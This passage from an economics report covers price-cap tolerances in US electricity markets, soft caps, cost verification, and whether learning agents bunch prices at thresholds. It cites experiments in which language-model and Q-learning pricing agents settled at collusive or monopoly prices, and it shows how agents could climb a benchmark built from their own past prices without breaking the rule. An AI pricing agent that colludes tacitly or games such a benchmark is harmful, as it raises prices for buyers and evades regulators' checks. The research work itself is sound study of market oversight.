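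The impact test has no counterpart in the pricing rules considered so far. It allows an unusual offer that has little effect on buyers, which reduces the harm from a bad reference level. But the operator can run the test only because it has everyone's offers and the software that computes a price from them. A regulator of online shops would need a model of demand to run a similar test.

### The tolerances in force

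In constrained areas, New England's tolerance is much narrower, at 50 percent of the reference level or $25 per MWh, whichever is lower, and the impact test uses the same figures. When the operator orders a plant to run above its minimum output and the plant's offer exceeds the local price, the tolerance is 10 percent and there is no impact test. This ordering is consistent with the formula for w, which implies that the band should be narrower when a seller is more likely to have market power.

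New York uses the same general tolerance as New England. Outside constrained areas, NYISO, the New York operator, measures a unit's offer against its reference level and allows an increase of 300 percent or $100 per MWh, whichever is lower. It also exempts offers below $25.

In New York's constrained areas, Fusar Bassini and colleagues give the tolerance as

2% × average price × 8,760 / constrained hours,

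where 8,760 is the number of hours in a year. The price and the hours come from the previous 12 months, and the general tolerance still applies if it is lower. The Capital area had 187 constrained hours in 2018 and an average price of $37.98, which gives a tolerance of $35.58. With 500 constrained hours, it would have been $13.31. The formula works like an annual budget: if prices rose by the full tolerance in every constrained hour, the average price for the year would rise by 2 percent. A regulator can set such a budget without knowing how accurate its reference levels are, but the result may be too narrow for a unit whose reference level is far off.

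PJM, whose market stretches from New Jersey to Illinois, builds the tolerance into sellers' cost-based offers instead. Under the rules in PJM's *Compliance Filing to Provide Prior Notice of May 26, 2026 Effective Date* (2026), the operator tests whether a supplier and the two largest other suppliers are jointly pivotal in relieving an overloaded line. A seller that fails has two eligible offers, one it priced freely and one based on cost (PJM, 2024), and the operator uses whichever is cheaper overall. For most units, the cost-based offer may include running costs plus the lower of 10 percent or $100 per MWh.

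There is no separate conduct or impact test. For a unit with running costs of $40, an offer of $60 is cut to at most $44. The seller keeps the 10 percent margin even if it asked for more, so exceeding the limit does not cause a sudden drop in its allowed offer. A 2004 order by the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) already listed cost plus 10 percent among PJM's existing caps.

The table compares the highest tolerated offer for a unit whose reference level and running cost are both $40 per MWh.

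| Rule | Highest tolerated offer | Offer after mitigation |
|---|---|---|
| ISO-NE, pivotal supplier | $140 | $40 |
| ISO-NE, constrained area | $60 | $40 |
| ISO-NE, manual dispatch | $44 | $40 |
| NYISO, outside constrained areas | $140 | $40 |
| New York's Capital area, 2018 figures | $75.58 | $40 |
| PJM, supplier that fails the screen | $44 | $44 |

PJM also widens the margin for units that it caps often and that earn too little to cover the costs their owners could avoid by closing them. If PJM caps such a unit in at least 60 percent of its running hours, the margin becomes 10 percent or $20, whichever is higher. The dollar figure rises to $30 at 70 percent and to $40 at 80 percent. At the 80 percent level, a unit with running costs of $40 could offer $80 instead of $44. The wider margin addresses the harm represented by L in the formula, which is that a plant bound by the cap in most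 hours may never earn enough to pay its fixed expenses.

A percentage tolerance fits better than a dollar amount when the main uncertainty is the price of fuel, because the error grows with the reference level. But a percentage leaves almost no room when the reference level is close to zero. Potomac Economics (2022), New York's market monitor, described this problem in a proposed test for suspiciously low offers. With a tolerance of 80 percent, a unit with a reference level of $1 would fail if it offered less than 20 cents. A minimum tolerance of $25 would let it offer as low as −$24. ISO-NE has similarly proposed a $3 minimum for one of its impact thresholds, for reserve services that it buys a day ahead.

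The general tolerance of 300 percent is hard to justify by estimation error alone. Market prices in New York and New England averaged around $30 per MWh in 2018 and 2019. Under this tolerance, a pivotal unit with a reference level of $30 could offer $120. By the formula for w, a band this wide makes sense only if reference levels can be wrong several times over, or if harmful overpricing is much less likely than driving plants out of business.

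Fusar Bassini and colleagues report that regulators have neither changed these thresholds since the early 2000s nor validated them with data. In a simulation using New England's recorded offers from 2019, tighter thresholds saved buyers between $350,000 and $980,000 per mitigated hour while affecting no more than 33 hours a year. The simulation held demand fixed, so the savings were transfers from sellers. It also did not allow companies to change their offers in response. In the real data, only some bidders lowered their offers noticeably when the screen was active.

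Companies do not necessarily take advantage of wide tolerances. The *2025 Assessment of the ISO New England Electricity Markets* (2026), by ISO-NE's External Market Monitor, finds little evidence that suppliers exercised market power in 2025. Competition may have kept offers low, in which case a tighter tolerance would have changed little that year. The finding doesn't show how the present tolerance would perform if competition weakened.

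### Soft caps

A soft cap allows prices above a threshold, but on different terms. California tried one during its electricity crisis, and *Experimental Evidence about the Persistence of High Prices in a Soft-Cap Auction* (Mount, Thomas and colleagues) describes how it worked. From December 2000, offers below $150 per MWh competed in an ordinary auction, where every accepted seller received the price of the highest accepted offer. The operator could also accept offers above $150, but it paid each of those sellers only their own asking price. Prices stayed high through the winter, and FERC abandoned the soft cap in May 2001.

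The soft cap was meant to stop one high offer from raising the price of everything else. In an ordinary auction, a company can offer most of its capacity cheaply, ask a very high price for a small part, and receive the high price on all of it. A soft cap removes this advantage, but the company can still earn a high price by offering all of its capacity above the cap.

Mount and colleagues tested this in the laboratory in 2001 and 2002. In each market, six participants acted as electricity suppliers, each with 100 megawatts (MW) of capacity split into five blocks. Half of that capacity cost $20 per MWh to run, and the most expensive block normally cost about $52. Demand varied between roughly 410 and 570 MW, so buyers usually needed some of the expensive blocks. The soft cap was $75, and no offer could exceed $100. Participants earned real money in proportion to their profits.

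Eighteen students, in three groups of six, played 50 rounds of an ordinary auction and then 50 rounds with the soft cap. Prices averaged $90.15 in the ordinary auction and $90.23 under the soft cap. The researchers raised the cost of the smaller blocks by $30 for part of each experiment. When costs returned to normal, the average price in the ordinary auction fell from $94.11 to $86.20. Under the soft cap it rose from $87.12 to $93.34, but this rise was not statistically significant.

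The two averages are not directly comparable, because every student played the ordinary auction first and had more experience by the time of the soft cap. The high-cost rounds also came at the start of the soft-cap experiment but later in the ordinary one. Mount and colleagues attribute the rising price under the soft cap to learning by some students, who at first kept their habit from the ordinary auction of making low offers for their largest block and later raised those offers above $75.

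Results from a second group, 18 professionals from the power industry, show that sellers can learn to exploit a soft cap during a temporary cost increase. In earlier sessions with constant costs, they had sold most of their capacity below the cap. They then took part in 25 rounds that included a period of high costs, which made offers above $75 reasonable. They averaged $78.50 while costs were high and still averaged $75.95 after costs returned to normal. Their average over the whole experiment was $77.22, well below the students' figure.

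Allowing buyers to cut their demand made more difference to prices than the soft cap did. When up to 100 MW of demand could drop out at prices between $60 and $90, the students' average price fell to $74.64 under the soft cap and $77.94 in the ordinary auction. In the rounds after costs returned to normal, the ordinary auction was slightly cheaper, at $71.90 against $72.88 under the soft cap.

California's soft cap would not affect the pricing agents in the two-seller example, because each agent already receives its own price and a high price from one does not automatically raise what the other is paid. A soft cap for such agents would have to affect the seller's own profit. Amazon does this when it lists a high-priced offer but keeps it out of the Buy Box, so the seller can still charge the price but loses sales.

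### Exceptions backed by verified costs

Another kind of soft cap lets sellers exceed the threshold if they can show that their costs are high. US electricity markets use this approach for very high offers. They had long applied a flat cap of $1,000 per MWh, which FERC described in 2014 as a backstop to the mitigation of individual offers. Because of high gas prices in the winter of 2013–14, FERC thought this benchmark might be too low for gas-fired plants to recover their costs.

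The present rule comes from FERC (2016). Each unit may offer up to $1,000 or its verified cost, whichever is higher. When the operator calculates market prices, it counts verified offers only up to $2,000. A plant with verified costs of $2,500 can therefore offer $2,500, but its offer cannot raise the market price above $2,000. This resembles California's soft cap, except that the seller has to justify the higher price.

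Verification also needs a tolerance, because the operator has to estimate costs too. For an offer above $1,000, PJM adds 10 percent to the fuel price at a nearby trading hub, multiplies the result by the amount of fuel the unit needs, and then allows the usual margin above cost. If a plant needs 10 units of gas per MWh and gas costs $100 per unit, its fuel costs $1,000 per MWh, and an offer of up to about $1,200 passes the screen.

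If an offer fails the screen, the operator lowers it when setting market prices. The new figure is the greater of $1,000 and the highest part of the offer that passed. The seller can submit documents to challenge the decision.

The usual 10 percent margin would add a generous $150 to a cost of $1,500. PJM's *Compliance Filing Concerning the Offer Cap Rule* (2017) records that FERC limited all additions above cost to $100 per MWh for offers above $1,000. Above $2,000, PJM allows no addition. The percentage covers ordinary uncertainty about costs, and the dollar limit keeps the margin from growing when prices are already extreme.

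ISO-NE, New England's grid operator, lets sellers correct their reference levels before it tests their offers. A company that expects to pay more for fuel than ISO-NE has assumed can submit its own figure if the difference is at least 10 percent or $2.50 per unit of fuel, whichever is lower. ISO-NE then recalculates the reference level. The company must support its figure within five business days with an invoice, a supplier's quote or a published price. If it fails to do so for a period when it was pivotal or in a constrained area, it loses the right to submit fuel prices for two months, or for six months after a repeated failure.

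Gas prices in New England rose by 105 percent in 2025, according to the External Market Monitor for ISO-NE, and were the main reason real-time electricity prices rose by about 70 percent. A tolerance wide enough to absorb such a change would give sellers a very large margin in ordinary times. Updating the reference level allows a much narrower tolerance.

A verified cost increase should not usually raise the limit by the same amount. In the two-seller example, the competitive price rises by only two thirds of any increase in unit cost. If both sellers' costs rose by 1.5, raising the limit by the full amount would take it from 5 to 6.5, which is 0.5 above the new competitive price of 6. Coordinating agents would charge 6.5 because it is still below their new monopoly price of 7.25.

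Verifying a seller's costs also corrects only part of the benchmark error. The competitive price rises with demand, but a seller whose costs have not changed could not justify a higher price even with perfect records. A power plant's main cost is fuel, which it buys at published prices and burns at a measurable rate. A hotel or landlord has no comparable record of what one more room or flat costs to supply, and much of its price in a busy period reflects scarcity. For hotels and landlords, a rule-maker would have to rely more on a wider band or on a benchmark that follows demand.

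## Whether learning agents settle just under the threshold

A tolerance band of 0.5 costs buyers the full 0.5 only if agents raise their prices to its edge. The calculations so far assume that coordinating agents have already found their best price, so they price at the edge whenever that is profitable. A learning agent may stop somewhere else. Where it stops also matters to an investigator, because bunching, a pile-up of prices at the threshold, is evidence that the rule is holding prices down.

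### Which agents should bunch

An agent has a reason to price at the threshold only if it would charge more without the rule and the rule makes exceeding the threshold unprofitable. A hard cap always makes it unprofitable. A linear penalty does so if its slope is at least the rate at which profit rises with price at the threshold, and a fixed fine does so if it exceeds the most an agent could gain by pricing higher. A smooth penalty, such as a quadratic one, never does because its slope at the threshold is zero.

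Suppose a market contains many pairs of coordinating sellers like the pair in the two-seller example, with unit costs spread evenly between 0 and 3. A pair with cost c prefers a price of (11 + c)/2, so without a rule, prices are spread evenly between 5.5 and 7. With a threshold of 6, a third of the pairs already prefer a price below 6, so the rule doesn't affect them. How the other pairs respond depends on the shape of the rule.

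| Rule above 6 | Share of pairs at exactly 6 | Prices above 6 |
|---|---|---|
| None | none | spread evenly up to 7 |
| Hard cap | two thirds | none |
| Linear penalty, slope 1 | one third | spread evenly up to 6.5 |
| Fixed fine of 0.25 | one third | none up to 6.5, then spread evenly up to 7 |
| Quadratic penalty, slope 4(p − 6) | none | spread evenly up to 6.33 |

The linear penalty lowers each affected pair's best price by 0.5, but not below 6. Pairs whose preferred price was between 6 and 6.5 now charge 6, and those with higher preferred prices charge between 6 and 6.5. The fine keeps the same third of pairs at 6. A pair's gain from charging its preferred price instead of 6 is the square of the difference between the two, and for these pairs that gain does not exceed the fine. The remaining pairs pay the fine and charge their preferred prices, so no pair charges between 6 and 6.5.

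Competing pairs with the same costs charge between 3.67 and 5.67, so a threshold of 6 does not affect them. If the benchmark were far too low and the threshold were 4, a hard cap would make every competing pair with a cost above 0.5 bunch at that price. Bunching therefore shows that sellers would have charged more without the cap, but not that they were colluding.

### Measuring a pile-up

Economists developed the usual measure of bunching to study income tax, where the rate rises at published income levels. Emmanuel Saez's method compares the number of taxpayers at such a level with the number expected if incomes were distributed smoothly. The excess shows how strongly people respond to the higher rate.

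The same calculation works for prices. In the example with the linear penalty, a third of the pairs charge prices in the 0.5-wide range just below 6, and a third charge exactly 6. If the distribution would have continued above 6 as it does below, the pairs at 6 are those that would have charged between 6 and 6.5 without the penalty. An investigator can then conclude, without knowing any seller's costs, that a penalty slope of 1 lowers prices by up to 0.5.

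Henrik Kleven and Mazhar Waseem adapted the method to notches, which produce both a cluster at the threshold and a gap above it. An agent that sets a price inside the gap has not fully responded to the rule. Such agents would include those still experimenting and those that stopped learning too early.

The hardest part is establishing which prices would have been at the threshold anyway. If the benchmark is correct and the rule has no tolerance band, competing agents in the two-seller example charge exactly 5 with or without the rule, so their prices all cluster at the threshold even though the rule has no effect. Sellers may also favour round numbers, and a program that clips prices can itself create a cluster at the limit, as the simulated walker did.

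Moving the threshold is the most convincing check. If it rises from 5.5 to 5.8 and the cluster of prices just below it moves too, the rule is the likely cause. Researchers who use simulations can also train the same agents again without the rule and compare the results, whereas tax economists have to estimate what taxpayers would have done from a fitted curve.

### What keeps a learner away from the threshold

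When agents can choose from only a few prices, none may equal the threshold. Suppose coordinating agents can charge only 4.4, 4.8, 5.2, 5.6 or 6. A hard cap of 5.5 holds them at 5.2. A linear penalty with slope 4 that starts at 5.5 leaves them at 5.6, because the penalty of 0.4 is smaller than the profit they gain by moving up from 5.2. An investigator who looked for a cluster of prices at exactly 5.5 would miss both responses.

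Random exploration has a similar effect when the rule contains a notch. Some agents choose the centre of a price range and draw each price at random from that range. Suppose the range extends 0.2 on either side of the centre, and the rule charges a fine of 3 above 5.5. If coordinating agents centred their prices on 5.5, they would pay the fine half the time. Their best centre is 5.3, which keeps every draw at or below the threshold. With a linear penalty of slope 4, their best centre is 5.5, because prices slightly above the threshold incur only a small penalty. A Q-learning agent needs such a margin less, because it credits each profit to the price it charged, so a fine incurred while exploring a higher price does not count against the threshold price.

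Noisy demand makes it hard for agents to learn that pricing at the threshold is more profitable than pricing slightly below it. At a common price of 5.5, each coordinating agent earns 0.21 more than at 5.4. If random demand gives each period's profit a standard deviation of 2, an agent needs more than 700 periods at each price before that difference is twice its standard error. It needs only about four periods at each price to learn that 5.6, with a fine of 3, is worse than 5.5. Agents in a noisy market should therefore learn quickly not to exceed the threshold, but their prices may vary below it for a long time.

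An agent can also stop learning while charging some other price. Chica, Guo and Lerman (2026), in *Learning to Charge More*, analyse Q-learning agents that experiment until a deadline and afterwards always choose the price with the highest learned value. They prove that a common price becomes permanent if two conditions hold at the deadline. First, every agent gives that price the highest learned value, both in its current situation and in the situation where all sellers have just charged that price. Second, in the latter situation, no other price has a learned value above what the common price would earn if the agents charged it forever.

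Neither condition requires the price to be the agents' best choice. If an agent has never tried to undercut its rival, the value of undercutting in its table is still zero, and the agent will not try it after the deadline. Chica and colleagues show that this happens with positive probability even when every value starts at zero. The proof requires only that the price earn a positive profit, so the competitive price can become permanent in the same way as a collusive one.

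Under a cap of 6, two agents could therefore lock in at 5.5 and never discover that they would both earn more at 6. The same reasoning suggests that they could lock in above the threshold of a penalty if their reward after the penalty stays positive. The proof gives only a lower bound on how often this happens, which counts only runs in which both agents charge the same price in every period of experimentation. With 15 prices and two agents, that bound is at most about 1 in 50,000, but the true probability could be much higher.

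### Simulated power companies

The most direct evidence of bunching by software agents comes from a simulation of California's electricity market. In *Agent-Based Simulation of an Automatic Mitigation Procedure*, Entriken and Wan (2005) let computer agents choose offers to maximise their profits in a market with two locations. They varied demand and the capacity of the line between the locations, and ran the simulation with and without the mitigation procedure that California's operator had proposed. The procedure lowered prices when they would otherwise have reached the market's overall price cap.

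According to Fusar Bassini and colleagues, bidders that knew when screening was active in this simulation raised their offers up to the mitigation threshold. Theory predicts this for sellers with market power that face a notch. But these bidders had information that real companies often lack, so the result is stronger evidence of the incentive to bunch than of agents' ability to find the threshold by trial and error.

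Yu, Liu and Price (2010), in *Evaluation of Market Rules Using a Multi-Agent System Method*, tested agents that had to learn. They built a model of the western US grid with 225 connection points and used Q-learning to set the offers of 23 generators in California. Once a day, each generator chose a markup of 0 to 16 percent over its cost and a price for reserve services. They ran each scenario 15 times, using 184 days of demand data from May to October 2004.

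The mitigation rule resembled PJM's, with a limit of cost plus 10 percent. Buyers paid on average 9.7 percent more without the rule, and 2 percent more with it, than if every generator had offered its power at cost. Without the rule, the largest generator earned 47.9 percent more than under competition, but with the rule it gained nothing from strategic offers.

The rule clearly restrained prices, but there is little sign that offers settled at the limit. Yu and colleagues report the preferred markups of two large generators on one high-demand day in one run. The generators preferred markups of 12 and 8 percent without the rule, and 8 and 4 percent with it. The numbering of the actions suggests that markups rose in steps of 4 percentage points. If so, 8 percent was the highest available markup below the limit, and one generator may have been as close to the limit as its choices allowed, while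 the other was a step lower.

Even the 8 percent markup is weak evidence of bunching, because the operator reduced excessive offers to the limit without further penalty. A generator that wanted a 10 percent markup could have asked for 12 or 16 percent and received 10 percent whenever the rule applied. These generators may have preferred a lower markup because higher offers would have lost sales to smaller rivals, as happened at the highest markup in the runs without the rule.

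The agents may also have had too little time to learn. Each one distinguished at least 12 situations and 11 actions, so its table had at least 132 cells, and over 184 days the average cell received fewer than two visits. The markup an agent preferred on any single day could easily reflect a few lucky outcomes.

Ownership can remove the reason to bunch. In another experiment, Yu and colleagues gave some generators to utilities whose customers, at peak demand, needed twice as much power as the utility's own plant could supply. Such a utility loses more as a buyer than it gains as a seller when the market price rises. One of these generators quickly learned to offer a low markup at times of high demand, even without the mitigation rule, whereas it learned to offer a higher one under an independent owner.

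The Q-learning sellers in the platform experiment by Brero and colleagues settled at the highest displayed price, but they had no lower profitable price to choose.

### Language models with a stated ceiling

Language-model sellers can read a price limit in their instructions instead of discovering it through lost profit. Many commercial pricing tools already let a firm enter a minimum and a maximum price, according to *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*. The paper's experiments included a ceiling of 2.34 times the monopoly price (about 4.50, compared with a monopoly price of 1.92) to discourage the model from trying absurdly high prices.

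The sellers did not settle near the threshold. Under the instructions that produced the highest prices, their joint profits were close to the monopoly maximum, which would have been impossible at prices near 4.50, where almost nobody buys. Theory predicts this when the preferred price is far below the threshold, and the result suggests that a large number in the instructions does not attract prices by itself. It does not show how the sellers would have responded to a ceiling below their preferred price.

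*How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) reports cases where prices did reach the ceiling. In its main market, sellers offer identical goods at a unit cost of 0.10. The cheapest seller serves all buyers, and sellers tied for the lowest price split them equally. Buyers want 1,000 units at any price up to 0.36 and none above it. With two sellers and a grid of 21 prices, the competitive range is 0.100 to 0.126.

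The researchers varied what information the model received and how it set prices. In one arrangement, it received the full recent history, including its rival's prices, and chose one price each period. In another, it received a summary of its own results and set the probability of charging each price for the next 25 or 50 periods. Most runs used Google's Gemini 3 Flash.

| Sellers | Runs | Average lowest price near the end |
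|---|---|---|
| Two, full history | 5 | 0.322 |
| Two, summary, new plan every 25 periods | 10 | 0.113 |
| Two, summary, new plan every 50 periods | 10 | 0.113 |
| Three, full history | 1 | 0.26 |
| Four, full history | 1 | 0.36 |

In the run with four sellers, all of them charged exactly 0.36 from period 74 onwards. Two sellers run by another model, GPT-5.6 Terra, also charged 0.36 in almost every period with reasoning switched off. With medium reasoning, their average price was slightly lower, at about 0.34. The results for three and four sellers, and for GPT-5.6 Terra, come from single runs, so the differences between them could be due to chance.

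The 0.36 ceiling was also the monopoly price, so these prices may not be bunching, although they look like it. Sellers that coordinated perfectly would have charged 0.36 even without a ceiling, because no buyer would have paid more. The instructions for the full-history sellers also presented the ceiling as a fact about demand. They stated that no customer would pay more, which in this market revealed the monopoly price. A regulator's cap would not normally give sellers this information.

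One mixed run contains prices just below the ceiling. A seller with the full history faced one that received summaries but could see its rival's prices and made a new plan every period. Over the last 100 periods, the full-history seller always charged the ceiling price of 0.36. The other seller charged 0.36 about two thirds of the time and otherwise 0.347, one grid step less. Each time it undercut, it captured the whole market, and it ended up with 66 percent of the two sellers' profit. It priced below the ceiling to undercut its rival rather than to avoid a penalty, so prices can cluster one step under a threshold because of competition between sellers.

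A second set of experiments by Bichler and colleagues helps show whether sellers settle at the monopoly price or at the highest price available. The experiments used the logit market, and in some runs the model chose from a list of 21 prices between 1.40 and 2.00. On that list, 1.91 and 1.94 were practically tied as the most profitable common price. Sellers that saw the full history settled at an average of 1.95 when they named a price and 1.94 when they gave probabilities, with five runs of each. Both averages are close to the monopoly price, but the top of the list is only two steps above 1.94, so this is modest evidence that the sellers were responding to profit rather than simply moving to the top of the list.

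Most conventional learning algorithms also moved away from the ceiling in the market for identical goods. Bichler and colleagues paired seven algorithms in every combination for 10 million periods. Twenty of the 21 combinations without the UCB algorithm ended in the competitive range. UCB favours prices that have earned well or that it has rarely tried. When both sellers used UCB, prices ended about 93 percent of the way from cost to the ceiling. The same price limit in the same market therefore affects prices very differently depending on the learning method.

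### Power companies under screening

Electricity markets allow a test on human firms, because the operator screens offers against a threshold only at some times. Fusar Bassini and colleagues used hourly offers from New York and New England between March 2018 and December 2019 to test whether a company lowers the highest price in its offer when screening becomes active. The highest price matters because a single failing price can cause the operator to lower the entire offer.

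The researchers compared offers in hours just on either side of the point where screening begins. Comparing all screened hours with all unscreened hours would mislead, because screening begins when a company has more market power and therefore more reason to charge a high price. In New England, screening starts when the supply available from other companies, divided by demand plus reserves, falls to 1. A company with a ratio of 0.99 has hardly more market power than one with 1.01, so a sudden difference in their offers is probably a response to screening. The researchers made a similar comparison in New York, where screening depends on congestion.

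In the main analysis, top offers across all companies fell by about $1.10 per MWh in New England and $0.96 in New York, but neither fall was statistically distinguishable from zero. Estimates for individual bidders differed considerably.

| | New England | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Bidders analysed | 74 | 75 |
| Bidders with a significant response | 24 to 26 | 10 to 17 |
| Share of those analysed | 32 to 35% | 13 to 23% |
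| Median change among them, per MWh | −$4.39 to −$5.03 | −$8.64 to −$9.87 |

The ranges cover the main analysis and a version that allows for uncertainty about when screening was active. The paper's summary reports 30 to 40 percent of bidders per market, but this fits only New England. The counts also include bidders that raised their top offers significantly. In New England, at least three quarters of the significant responses were reductions. In New York, at least a quarter were increases, which are hard to explain as attempts to avoid the penalty. The New York estimates are also less reliable because the researchers did not know where each plant was and had to use a market-wide average for congestion.

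Chance alone cannot easily explain the New England result. With 74 tests at the 5 percent significance level, about four bidders would appear to respond even if none did. The bidders with significant responses were also larger, with a median capacity of 243.5 MW compared with 99.3 MW for all bidders. Large companies are more often pivotal and probably better at predicting when the operator will screen them.

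An offer that fell by $5 did not necessarily settle at the threshold. Testing for bunching requires each unit's exact reference level, which is confidential, so the researchers estimated it from the unit's offers over the previous 90 days. For a pivotal New England unit with a reference level below about $33, the threshold is four times that level, so a $5 error in the estimate shifts the apparent threshold by $20. Errors of this size would make even tightly bunched offers look widely spread.

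Offers may not have clustered sharply just under the tolerance. The operator overrides the price of an offer above the tolerance only if the offer also raises the market price too much. When Fusar Bassini and colleagues simulated New England's market under the existing rules, offers exceeded the tolerance in 9.71 percent of hours, but none raised the market price enough to fail this impact test. The operator's statistics also show no mitigation of this kind in 2019. A company that exceeded the tolerance therefore had little reason to expect a penalty. The price at which a penalty became likely depended on other companies' offers and changed from hour to hour.

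The researchers consider two explanations for the weak overall response. Companies may not have wanted to raise their prices much, which would make the rule unnecessary, or the thresholds may have been too loose to restrain them. They favour the second explanation, partly because the operator intervenes much more often under the stricter rules for plants it needs for reliability. A third possibility, which they list as a limitation, is that many companies could not tell when they were being screened. A pricing agent that learns only from profit would have the same difficulty if its rule switched on and off without notice.

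### Ceilings as focal points

Bunching under a binding rule lowers prices, because sellers that wanted to charge more come down to the threshold. Some economists worry that a published ceiling could instead raise prices. Sellers that want to coordinate but cannot talk to each other have to guess which price the others will choose, and the ceiling gives them an obvious candidate, which economists call a focal point.

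In the two-seller example, competing agents charge 5, so a cap of 6 should not affect them. But if the cap became a focal point, they might both move up to 6, and a rule meant to protect buyers would raise the price by 1. Prices would also bunch at 6 if the cap were holding down sellers who would otherwise charge more. To tell a focal point from this ordinary bunching, an investigator has to know whether the sellers would have charged more or less than 6 without the cap.

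Knittel and Stango (2003), in *Price Ceilings as Focal Points for Tacit Collusion*, examined this question with data on American credit cards in the 1980s, when many states limited the interest rate that card issuers could charge. An earlier working paper with the same title reports that well over half of the issuers charged exactly the maximum. Some had high costs and would have charged more if allowed, so the researchers used a statistical model to separate them from issuers that matched a ceiling above their competitive rate.

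They concluded that collusion at ceilings that did not bind was common in the early 1980s. It became harder to sustain by the end of the decade, as the market became national and issuers from different states competed with each other. In the working paper, they also found that this collusion was less likely where the ceiling was higher and more likely where a few issuers dominated the market. This pattern fits the theory of collusion, since sellers are more tempted to undercut a ceiling that is far above the competitive price. The conclusion depends on the model's estimate of what each issuer would have charged without a ceiling, which nobody observed.

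Evidence from petrol prices supports the same conclusion, but more weakly. Giberson's *When Price Ceilings Become Price Targets* describes a study of Canadian price ceilings that found prices were 1 to 1.2 cents per litre higher where ceilings existed. The researchers suggested that the ceilings had become focal points, but could not confirm collusion without data on individual firms. Governments may also be more likely to impose ceilings where prices are already rising.

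A laboratory experiment reached the opposite conclusion. *Price ceilings as focal points? An experimental test*, a chapter published in 2009 and listed under Hinloopen and Normann, compared markets with and without a ceiling. Prices were lower with the ceiling, and the one-shot Nash price predicted them accurately. The researchers controlled whether a market had a ceiling, which gave them a comparison that the credit card study lacks. But laboratory sellers have far less time to reach an understanding with each other than banks that compete for years.

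The two results are compatible if a ceiling helps only sellers that are already close to coordinating. Sellers with enough time may not need a ceiling. *Learning to Coordinate*, a study of 15 years of petrol prices in one city, found that dominant firms created their own focal points by leading price changes and experimenting with prices. The change took about three years and raised retail margins, and removing a published ceiling would not have prevented it.

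The focal-point argument could apply to a language model but not to a Q-learning agent. A Q-learning agent has no representation of the cap as a published number. If a program deletes the prices above the cap from the agent's table, nothing distinguishes the highest remaining price from the others. The agent's prices could rise towards the cap only because of the profits it observes or the way it explores. A language model can read the cap, infer that its rival may have read it too, and choose it for that reason. The runs in which sellers settled at 0.36 are consistent with this, but they are equally consistent with a search for the monopoly price.

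### Tests that would separate the explanations

None of these experiments on learning agents varied only the threshold. The logit market would suit such a test because its competitive price of 1.47 is well below its monopoly price of 1.92. Researchers could train agents that reach about 1.90 without a cap, then cap their prices at 1.60, 1.70 and 1.80 in separate runs. If the agents respond as theory predicts, the cluster of prices should move with the cap. Testing a linear penalty, which creates a kink, and a fixed fine, which creates a notch, at the same thresholds would show whether learners also produce the different patterns expected from each.

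Testing for a focal point requires agents that normally price low. In the study by Bichler and colleagues, language-model sellers that saw only summaries and made a new plan every 50 periods averaged 1.53 in the logit market. A stated ceiling of 1.80 should not change that price unless the sellers treat 1.80 as a focal point. The test would also need to vary the wording, because "no customer would pay more than 1.80" describes demand, while "the regulator forbids prices above 1.80" describes a rule. If only the first statement raised prices, the sellers would probably be responding to what they had learned about their customers.

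## Benchmarks that the agents' own prices can move

The calculations so far assume the benchmark stays fixed while the agents adjust to it. In practice, rule-makers often compute the benchmark from the sellers' own prices, as with many electricity reference levels and Amazon's caps in Germany. Under such a rule, a seller that raises its price today also raises the limit it will face later.

### A benchmark that follows the last price

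Suppose a hard cap lets each seller in the two-seller example charge up to 2 percent more than the price in the last period. Coordinating agents start at 5 and raise the price by the full 2 percent each period, charging 5.10 in the first period, 5.20 in the second and 5 × 1.02ⁿ in the nth. The price reaches 6.47 after 13 periods. In the 14th, the cap rises above the monopoly price of 6.5, and the agents stop at 6.5 because a higher price would reduce their combined profit. They never break the rule, and an investigator who compared each price with that period's benchmark would find a gap of at most 2 percent.

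Competing agents would stay at 5, since neither gains by charging more. If the benchmark starts too low, at 4, they raise their prices to 5 in 12 periods and stop there. If the demand intercept rises from 11 to 14, the competitive price rises to 6, and they reach it from 5 in 10 periods. This self-correction is the main attraction of a benchmark based on past prices, because the regulator needs no model of cost or demand. But while prices are rising, the regulator can't tell from a series of 2 percent increases whether the agents are approaching the competitive price or moving above it.

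Removing the band stops the climb, but a cap equal to the last price can only stay level or fall. If a learning agent tries a price of 4.5 once, it can never charge more than 4.5 again.

Averaging over more periods slows the rise in prices. The average of the last n prices reflects the price level about (n + 1)/2 periods ago, so agents that stay 2 percent above that average raise their price by roughly 4/(n + 1) percent per period.

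| Periods in the average | Rise per period | Periods until the limit passes 6.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 14 |
| 10 | 0.36% | 70 |
| 90 | 0.044% | about 570 |

With a 90-day average and daily pricing, the climb takes about 19 months. Hourly pricing hardly shortens it, because the window still covers 90 days. A longer window slows the climb but also delays legitimate increases. When the competitive price jumps from 5 to 6, competing agents under the 90-period average need almost 390 periods to reach 6.

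### Anchoring the benchmark to cost

A benchmark calculated from cost and demand does not change with the agents' prices. If the benchmark is 5, the top of a 2 percent band around it stays at 5.10 however long the agents charge 5.10.

A rule-maker could also blend the two, for instance by giving equal weight to a cost-based anchor of 5 and the last price. Prices then stop climbing at 5.20. With 10 percent of the weight on the anchor, they stop at 6.22, and with less than about 8.5 percent, they pass the monopoly price. However, blending does not dilute an error in the anchor. If the anchor is 6 instead of 5, the equal-weight rule lets coordinating agents reach 6.24, which is 1.04 higher, because the error gradually raises past prices, which in turn raise the benchmark.

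New York's tariff lets the grid operator, NYISO, anchor the benchmark at its discretion. NYISO sets a plant's reference level at the mean or median of its accepted offers over 90 days, whichever is lower, and adjusts it for fuel prices. It counts only offers for weekday daytime hours in "competitive periods". Using the lower figure makes manipulation harder. If a seller that offers at 5 raises 40 percent of its offers to 6.5, the mean rises to 5.6 but the median stays at 5, so the seller has to raise at least half of its offers to move the reference level. NYISO may also drop offers that would move the level far from the plant's marginal cost. If the level still does not approximate that cost, NYISO can substitute its own cost estimate or an average of competitive offers from similar plants.

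These safeguards require the operator to know roughly what the cost is. Basing the benchmark on costs stops sellers from moving it through their prices, but they may still move it by misreporting those costs. *Redesigning Automated Market Power Mitigation in Electricity Markets* (Adelowo and Bohland, 2022) points out that companies have an incentive to overstate their costs, for example by reporting that a plant burns more fuel per unit of power than it does, and that regulators cannot verify all of the figures. The paper adds that PJM, which relies on cost-based levels, has not solved this problem, and that its market monitor has described companies reporting costs strategically.

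### The market average

Another way to weaken a seller's influence is to compare its price with the average across all sellers, as Chica and colleagues did in their penalty experiment. In the two-seller example, suppose the penalty is k for each unit by which a seller's price exceeds the average. If both sellers charge the same price, even 6.5, neither is penalized, however large k is.

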